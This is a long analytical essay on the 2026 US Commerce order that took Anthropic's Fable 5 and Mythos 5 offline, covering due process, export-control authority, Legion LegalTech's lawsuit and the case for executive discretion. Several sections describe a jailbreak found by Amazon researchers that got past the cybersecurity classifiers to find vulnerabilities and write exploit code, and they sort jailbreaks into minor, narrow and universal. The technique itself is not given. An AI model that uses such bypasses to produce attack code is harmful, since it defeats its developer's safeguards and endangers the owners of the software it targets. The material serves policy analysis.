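# Due process when a government cuts off access to a frontier AI model

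## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered the San Francisco AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the episode, this was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to an AI model.

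The United States had no settled procedure for taking a commercial AI model off the market, and the order started an argument about what one should include. Lawyers treat this as a matter of due process, a government's duty to give notice, reasons and a fair chance to answer when it takes away a protected interest. For an AI model, the practical questions are what the government must show before it acts, how much warning it must give, which officials decide, how a company gets an order lifted, and what happens in the meantime to customers who depend on the model.

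### The two models and their safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In its launch post of June 9, Anthropic described them as one underlying model with two levels of protection. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions.

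Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted companies and infrastructure operators use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic restricted access because a model that can find unknown flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and the company wanted to know who was using it.

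A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers, but only for requests that the company blocks as a precaution and thinks very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a single specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic warned at launch that it could probably never rule out universal jailbreaks. Its outside testers had not found one in Fable 5, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief early test. The June order followed the discovery of a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor but that administration officials considered a threat to national security.

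### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government about the launch in advance. A source close to the company said that officials did not object, Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters cited a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. Both statements come from Anthropic's side. Either way, the company had no licence to apply for. An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 invited developers to share frontier models with the government before release, but it expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out.

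The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the week of its launch. They found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

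The parties disagree about what happened on Friday before the order. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining further. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to cooperate and the administration then acted reluctantly. The accounts differ by hours, but in all of them only about a day passed between Amazon's warning and a binding order. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, officials had time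 to raise the matter with Anthropic sooner.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., as it recorded that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Reuters, whose reporter saw a copy. Anthropic complained that he gave no details of the security concern. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5, three days after its release.

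### Why an order about foreign nationals reached every user

CADE noted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. The shutdown resulted from how export law treats people and from the speed of the order.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Lawyers dispute whether the department may use such a letter on an AI model. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, export law treats the release as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle as well as a user in Toronto. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom needed the models for their work.

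An online service can usually block a whole country, because an internet connection shows roughly where a user is. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries in June. Citizenship is much harder to establish, because a Canadian engineer's connection from Seattle looks the same as an American colleague's. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Any answer to a user the company had failed to identify as foreign could have violated the order, so Anthropic turned both models off for all users and left its other models running.

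According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not feasibly block only foreign persons "on short notice". With a few weeks to prepare, Anthropic might have been able to keep the models running for customers whose status it could confirm. Access later returned through a list of approved organisations, which suggests that something like this was workable. It is unclear how long a proper nationality check would have taken to build, but at least part of the harm to American users, whom the order did not target, came from its timing.

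### The return of the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the talks had stalled with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26. In a second letter, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under restriction, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it has fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who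 would be using it.

On June 30 Lutnick announced that the June 12 controls "are withdrawn", in a post that Fox Business quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report and had promised to work with the government on future releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on July 1, first on its own platforms and soon after through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

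The commonly cited 18 days is the time from the order to its withdrawal. The public went without Fable 5 for slightly longer, and the organisations on Lutnick's list could expect Mythos 5 back after about two weeks.

### Withdrawal orders and own-use bans

The June directive is a withdrawal order, which is a government order that in effect makes a developer stop offering a model to some or all users. The definition is based on an order's effect because its wording can mislead. For example, the June directive set a licence requirement for foreigners, but it caused Americans to lose access too.

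An own-use ban is a government's decision to stop using a developer's models, and governments sometimes extend it to their contractors. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon involved such a ban, which left the public's access to Claude unchanged. In February 2026, the company refused to drop two contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk. That designation is a finding that a supplier could be used to sabotage government systems, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts.

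The two disputes raise different questions of fairness, although they involve the same company and the same administration within four months, and officials invoked national security in both. A government that stops buying a product acts as a customer, and customers may normally take their business elsewhere. Even the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled for Anthropic in August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked. The court objected to the measures that went further, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. When a government orders a product withdrawn, it acts as a regulator from the start and prevents the company from supplying buyers who still want the product.

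In September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding a parallel exclusion under a different statute. Both rulings concern the own-use ban, so they apply to the June order only by analogy, and the analogy is weaker on some points than on others.

Some restrictions fit neither definition. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A company that agrees to such a request has no order to contest, and its customers may never learn what the government's concern was.

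### What due process would mean here

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and it protects companies as well as people. Someone who stands to lose a protected interest should get notice, the reasons, the evidence, a chance to respond and an impartial decision-maker. How much of each the government owes depends on the case, and courts give the government more leeway when national security is at stake.

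The June order seems to have provided some of the protections on that list, but only in limited form. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice, by its own account. The government gave a reason, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but no particulars. Anthropic said that the government had described a potential jailbreak to it only verbally, although the company had also reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. Amodei and his colleagues argued their case by telephone on Friday afternoon, after officials had told them that the controls were coming. As for an impartial decision-maker, the same cabinet secretary imposed, loosened and withdrew the controls.

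Much of the disagreement is about timing. A party can get a chance to answer an order before it takes effect, which lawyers call "pre-deprivation process", or to contest it afterward. American law uses both, sometimes in a single statute. The procurement law that the D.C. Circuit applied in the Pentagon case normally requires an agency head to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may exclude the supplier first, but must then provide notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable".

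The choice between a prior hearing and later review determines who bears the risk of a mistake while the parties argue. If the hearing comes first, a dangerous model may stay available for days or weeks until someone decides. Later review may leave a harmless model offline for as long, and its developer and customers would suffer from an error that might have been caught in a short conversation. Neither harm is easy to estimate in advance. A hearing could be a 48-hour exchange of technical reports rather than a trial, which would reduce the difference between the two options.

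### The safeguards in dispute and the positions on them

Members of Congress from both parties soon asked how the decision came about. Four House members wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), and five senators wrote to him and other officials on August 3 (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Their questions mostly concern four safeguards: evidence, notice, a defined channel, and limits on commercial damage.

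The House members asked for evidence supporting the order, namely the technical evaluations behind it, and asked whether other models on the market had the same capability. They also asked about notice, including when anyone in the executive branch had first raised a concern with Anthropic and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem.

With a defined channel, a developer knows in advance which office decides, what steps it follows, and where to send a response. In June, a chief executive passed the warning to the Treasury Secretary during a phone call about another matter, and the Commerce Department then issued the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

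The last safeguard protects people who had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives protested that the order had taken the best models away from defenders and created market uncertainty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. The senators asked how the administration would protect American customers, allied users and operators of critical infrastructure from such disruption in future.

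Three positions differ on how far these safeguards should bind the government. Supporters of executive discretion say officials who learn of a dangerous capability must be free to act immediately, on evidence they may be unable to share, and to settle the terms with the developer afterwards. Supporters of an emergency order with later review would also let the government cut off a model immediately, but would require it to justify the order soon afterwards to someone other than the official who issued it. Supporters of a statute want Congress to set published standards for when a model may be withdrawn and to require a hearing for the developer before an order takes effect.

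## How an export-control letter can switch off a model, and whether the law allows it

All three positions assume that the government has a lawful way to cut off a model. In June the Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which lets it act against a single company within hours and without publishing anything. Congress wrote that law to control goods, software and technical know-how. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who types a question into Claude and reads the answer has received any of those.

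### From the statute to the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The commerce secretary does most of this work through the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations. The act and the regulations both apply to "items", which the U.S. Code (2021) defines as commodities, software and technology.

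Exporters usually find out whether they need a licence by checking a published list, which gives each controlled item a classification number. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a number for model weights, the billions of values that make up a trained model. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and did not enforce it. Anthropic therefore had no entry on the list to check when it launched Fable 5.

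An "is informed" letter does not depend on the control list. Congress told the commerce secretary to set up ways of notifying people, "individually by specific notice" if necessary, that they need a licence for an export. Once a company receives the letter, exporting without a licence is unlawful. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, to stop sales to particular parties in China that might be working on weapons of mass destruction. It keeps the letters private and often follows them with public restrictions. The June letter differed mainly in its breadth, since Lutnick named two products but no particular customers.

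The government held no public rulemaking before sending the letter because Congress did not require one for a letter of this kind. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule and takes comments before the rule binds anyone. Congress exempted almost everything done under the 2018 Act from that duty. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the letter as a way to avoid the delay of rulemaking. The government has a reasonable case for avoiding that delay when it is worried about a shipment of chips, because a comment period would give the foreign buyer months to stock up.

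An "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, Kessler told the House committee, according to S&P Global. Those departments do review licence applications, so a licence for Anthropic to resume service would have involved four departments, although only one was needed to impose the requirement.

Such a licence would have been hard to use in any case. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated" licence, which BIS grants or refuses after looking at who will receive the item, where, and for what purpose. That process suits equipment shipped to a known buyer, but Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Congress's non-binding target for deciding a single application is about 30 days.

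### What Lutnick wrote and what he left out

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Newstimes' reprint of a Bloomberg article, quotes the main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, so a Canadian engineer in Seattle with a green card is not a foreign person.

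As legal grounds, Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation on exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence, and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls over new technologies. He did not connect either to facts about the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. He also did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's warning, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

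The reason Lutnick gave closely followed the wording of the regulation. This may be why Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported a fear of diversion to military intelligence.

The order was in writing, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A company that receives a written order knows what it must stop doing, and a court has something to examine, but the company has little chance of showing that officials made a mistake if it can't see their evidence.

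### The two legal grounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the regulation on military intelligence in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), partly because Congress had told the president to control Americans' dealings with foreign military intelligence services. Under paragraph (b), BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of an item's use in, or "diversion" to, military-intelligence work in certain countries. These include Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela.

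Lutnick used this paragraph to restrict exports to the whole world. The word "diversion" gives him some support, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Singapore, and a licence requirement for China alone would not cover that account. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for finding a risk. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. A ban on all exports to all foreigners is also hard to describe as a control on "specific exports". The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the British government's AI Security Institute lost access too. Nobody has suggested that Chinese intelligence was getting access through the institute.

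The other ground, section 4817 of the U.S. Code, has a more basic problem. The section sets out two steps. Under subsection (a), the president must establish a process in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Participants must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must also include a period for public notice and comment. Under subsection (b), the secretary then controls the "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", either through interim measures, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", or by publishing regulations.

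On the natural reading, an interim control covers the time between identifying a technology and issuing a permanent regulation. Lutnick seems to have used one before any identification. Commerce has not shown publicly that the departments ever identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or frontier models in general, and Kessler's testimony that the letter had no interagency review suggests that they did not do so for this letter. The four House members asked Lutnick about this in June. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove the comment period, because that period is part of the 2018 Act itself.

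BIS has already tried to speed up the process. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational", and disputes over which label fitted a technology sometimes delayed controls. BIS therefore decided to drop the labels and call anything it identifies a "Section 1758 technology", after the section's original number, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*. This avoids disputes over labels, but BIS still has to identify the technology.

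An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the section 4817 power before, so no earlier practice shows how officials understood it. If this ground failed, Lutnick could still rely on the military-intelligence regulation, which does not depend on the identification process. But that regulation applies only to exports, so the order's legality would then depend on whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

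### Whether a prompt and a reply amount to an export

Under the 2018 Act, an export includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is the deemed export described earlier. Applying either definition to Claude requires deciding what the item is. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, its outputs, and remote access to the running model.

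The weights are the easiest to fit into the law. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, so giving them to a foreigner looks much like handing over a blueprint. But the weights stay on the provider's servers when a customer uses Claude. A control on them would therefore apply to foreign employees who work with them directly, but not to ordinary users. Rozenshtein adds that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

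The model's outputs do reach the customer. The regulations treat information needed to develop or use a controlled item as "technology", and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for a user abroad, that code might count as controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have sent it out of the country. Mayer Brown also thinks the letter could mean something narrower than its wording suggests, and that BIS could be targeting dangerous outputs rather than claiming power over AI models in general.

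This is probably Commerce's best argument, but it justifies a narrower order than the one Lutnick signed. Most answers from Fable 5 have nothing to do with controlled items. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, without mentioning outputs or listing the items that they might help someone build. To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate those answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

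The order makes most sense if remote access is itself an export, and BIS has long taken the opposite view. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website in June, it treated the use of software over the internet as outside export controls if the customer receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule it said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Claude user sends text and gets text back, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model.

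Commerce would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation can transfer much of what a model can do, there is less difference between using the model and obtaining it. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss this argument because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

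Harvard Law Review replies by comparing the chatbot to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but BIS expressly left object code out of the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a chatbot does not make every use of it a release. The comparison works well for a foreign engineer in Seattle but is weaker for a user in Toronto, because software sent abroad is an export in any form. Even so, that user receives only answers, not a copy of the program. Distillation also had little to do with the events of June, when officials were worried about a jailbreak.

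Commerce could also argue that the statute is broad. Congress defined exports and technology by what they "include", which leaves room for things it did not list. It also told the president to apply controls regardless of the nature of the transaction. A court might let an agency apply such language to a new kind of product. BIS would still have to explain why its own regulations and opinions support the opposite reading, which Lutnick did not try to do in the letter.

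In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take it as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. It is only modest evidence, because a bill passed by one chamber in 2026 does not establish what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. It does show that the House thought the existing law doubtful enough to need changing.

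Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for published software. The regulations do not cover software that has been widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible argument for the company. The difficulty is that Anthropic published access to Fable 5, not the model itself. But Commerce cannot easily raise that objection, because it treats giving access as releasing the model. On that view, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public three days before the letter. The exception would not cover Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use.

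Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in a post that Gizmodo quoted that the letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Lutnick required a licence for exports, so if using a chatbot is not an export, Anthropic never needed a licence to serve its customers and could lawfully have left the models running. Commerce evidently read the letter more broadly. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of approved organisations, so he must have thought that they would otherwise need a licence to use Mythos 5.

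No sensible company would have tested the narrow reading in June, because a wrong guess could have led to criminal charges. When an order rests on unclear law and carries severe penalties, the recipient will usually obey its broadest reading, even if a court would later have upheld only part of it.

The government had other options, though none would easily have supported a worldwide cut-off. The 2018 Act also lets it control Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services, whether or not anything is exported. Commerce could have used that power to forbid Anthropic to serve users connected with those services, but not to forbid it to serve all other foreign users. The Treasury Department's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia. However, the statute behind them protects "informational materials", a category that arguably includes what a chatbot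 writes, and Treasury has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in a temporary classification category once it identifies the technical features of a model that concern it. Other developers would then know which models were covered.

### What a court could review

A company can ask a court to set aside most kinds of federal order it receives under the Administrative Procedure Act, as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code prevents this for export controls by exempting functions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, agency hearings and judicial review. The exceptions are for penalties and the separate rules on foreign boycotts. This has the rather perverse result that a company that defies a letter and faces a fine has better procedural rights than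 one that obeys.

The exemption dates to 1949, according to *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the federal government on procedure. At the time, Congress saw export controls as a temporary extension of wartime measures and as closely tied to foreign policy. ACUS found that the Commerce Department, facing little scrutiny from judges, had "little incentive to provide generally accessible explanations for its actions", and recommended repealing the exemption. It expected judges to give the department great latitude on security questions, but thought they could still review many legal and factual issues without interfering in foreign policy. Congress kept the exemption when it rewrote the law in 2018.

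Part 756 of the Commerce Department's regulations lets a person directly harmed by a BIS action appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau. The action normally stays in force during the appeal. Even if an "is informed" letter qualifies, an appeal would have offered Anthropic little, because the under secretary, Kessler, would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own superior. Anthropic negotiated with Lutnick's Commerce Department instead.

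Two kinds of claim usually survive an exemption like this one. A company can argue that an order violates the Constitution, for instance by denying due process, or that the official exceeded the powers Congress gave him. The second kind, called an *ultra vires* claim, is hard to win. The challenger normally has to show that the official disregarded a clear command in the statute, and offering a better reading of an ambiguous word is not enough.

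That standard changes which objections to the June order matter most. Commentators have written mainly about whether access is a "release", but a judge could find that word ambiguous and accept Commerce's reading. The argument from section 4817 is better suited to an *ultra vires* claim, because Congress plainly limited the power to technologies that the departments have already identified. Even if that argument succeeded, the regulation on military intelligence would remain as a separate ground for the order. A challenger might also cite the Act's statement of policy, in which Congress told officials to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", but it would be hard to prove that Lutnick gave the matter no consideration at all.

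### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot win back the competitive position it loses during a suspension.

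According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the 2018 Act and violated both the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the sanctions statute that Treasury uses. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the case.

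The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act has to overcome the exemption in section 4821. Legion would most likely argue that the exemption covers only functions exercised under the 2018 Act, and so does not cover an order outside the Act. That argument depends on whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order, so a judge might well apply the stricter *ultra vires* test anyway.

Legion argues that Fable 5 and its answers are protected informational materials. That claim may be stronger than it first appears. Congress wrote the protection into the 2018 Act twice, once for export controls in general and once for controls on emerging technologies, although Harvard Law Review describes it as a limit on sanctions that export regulations lack. If a court agreed that a chatbot's answers are informational materials, Commerce could not avoid the limit by pointing out that it had used an export-control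 statute rather than a sanctions statute. No court has decided whether they are, and a judge might distinguish an essay from working attack code.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. As of early December 2026, no ruling, dismissal or settlement in the case had become public. The withdrawal did not automatically end the lawsuit, but it gave the government a good argument for dismissal, since federal courts decide only live disputes and Legion had asked them to stop an order that no longer existed. Government lawyers have made this argument about export controls before. In *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (W.D. Tex. 2023), plaintiffs challenging limits on sharing computer files for 3-D printed guns asked for an injunction in 2021. Before the judge ruled on the request, the government said the case was moot because the State Department no longer regulated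 the files' export.

Legion can reasonably reply that a defendant cannot always end a case by stopping the conduct in question, especially if it remains free to start again, and that courts sometimes hear disputes that tend to end before a judge can reach them. Lutnick expressly kept open "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and 18 days is very little time to litigate. The government can answer that he tied any new requirement to a change in circumstances or a broken promise by Anthropic, which may never happen.

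If the judge dismisses the case as moot, Commerce could send another developer a similar letter before any court has decided whether access to a model is an export. That developer would face the same choice Anthropic did and would risk criminal penalties if it guessed wrong.

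## The case for leaving the cut-off to executive discretion

Supporters of executive discretion think the executive should be able to cut off access to a frontier AI model without a hearing or outside approval. Administration officials made similar arguments in posts and interviews during the June dispute. Long before that, judges and legal scholars had made more general arguments for deferring to the executive. Whether Commerce actually had the power to issue the June order is a separate question.

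### What officials said in June

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and used to be the White House's AI "czar", gave the fullest account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak of the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks wrote that officials then imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass of a cyberweapon's safeguards could hardly be minor.

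The last point is difficult for Anthropic to answer. Uren (2026) explains in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that the company's release strategy depends on the safeguards working, because a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would give every user the abilities of Mythos 5. An official who heard from a credible source that the safeguards had failed could cite Anthropic's own warnings as a reason to act.

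However, Sacks was giving a secondhand account, which he introduced as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in the first call. The two sides may be describing the same conversation. If Anthropic asked for details and kept the model running in the meantime, officials could easily have taken that as a refusal.

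Another official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick's letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. These reasons are compatible, but each implies a different condition for lifting the order. A new classifier would satisfy Sacks but would not patch the government's networks. Anthropic could not tell from the letter which problem it had to solve.

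During the February dispute over military uses of Claude, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*. The same objection to a company veto extends to a withdrawal order, because a president, unlike Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, can be voted out for misjudging a threat.

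Many critics of the June order accept much of this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary but agrees that private companies should not decide which risks society bears. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei himself had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Hegseth's argument supports giving the final decision to the government rather than a company, but it does not establish that a single cabinet secretary should make that decision without conditions, since Congress and the courts are also part of the government.

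### Harm can spread faster than a hearing

Speed is probably the best reason for discretion. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, any subscriber can use it the same afternoon. An attacker might then find a flaw in a hospital's software within hours, while the hospital needs weeks to test and install a patch. The government cannot recall attack code that a model has already written. The official who spoke of hardening also had some reason to worry about the government's own networks. According to Uren, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA shortened the deadlines in its patching rules for civilian agencies on June 10, two days before the order, citing the rise of AI-automated attacks.

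Alexander Hamilton made the general argument for executive discretion in *Federalist* No. 70, where he praised the "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" of a single executive. Its best-known modern defenders are the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency, because it alone has the information and speed to respond and because ordinary checks do the most harm when time is short. They concede that officials make mistakes under pressure, but see no reason to expect fewer from judges, who know less about an unfamiliar threat.

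Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, answered them in a 2009 article with the example of a hospital emergency room. Doctors and nurses there follow drilled protocols because they have very little time, and a tired person improvising under pressure is likely to miss something. In June, a protocol might have required an official to send Anthropic the technical report and get a written answer within a few hours. By the administration's own account, officials spent hours on Friday talking to the company, so there was time for that.

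The argument from speed is also weaker once the model is offline. On June 13 nobody could misuse Fable 5, and a hearing the following week would not have exposed anyone to an attack. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the White House needs the power to demand a model's removal and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. He thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, but he concludes from the evidence that there was no real jailbreak. One can consistently hold that Anthropic should have complied and that the government should have had to justify its demand soon afterwards.

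### The evidence may be classified

Officials sometimes learn of a threat from an intercepted message or an informant, and explaining their reasons could expose the source. The June decision may have been such a case. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised this with the company in their conversations about the jailbreak. Their silence could have been prudent, even if it looks unfair. If American intelligence had learned of the access by watching the group, a warning to Anthropic might have reached the group too. The suspicion was also plausible, since Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorised outsiders had reached the restricted model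 in April using information from a data breach.

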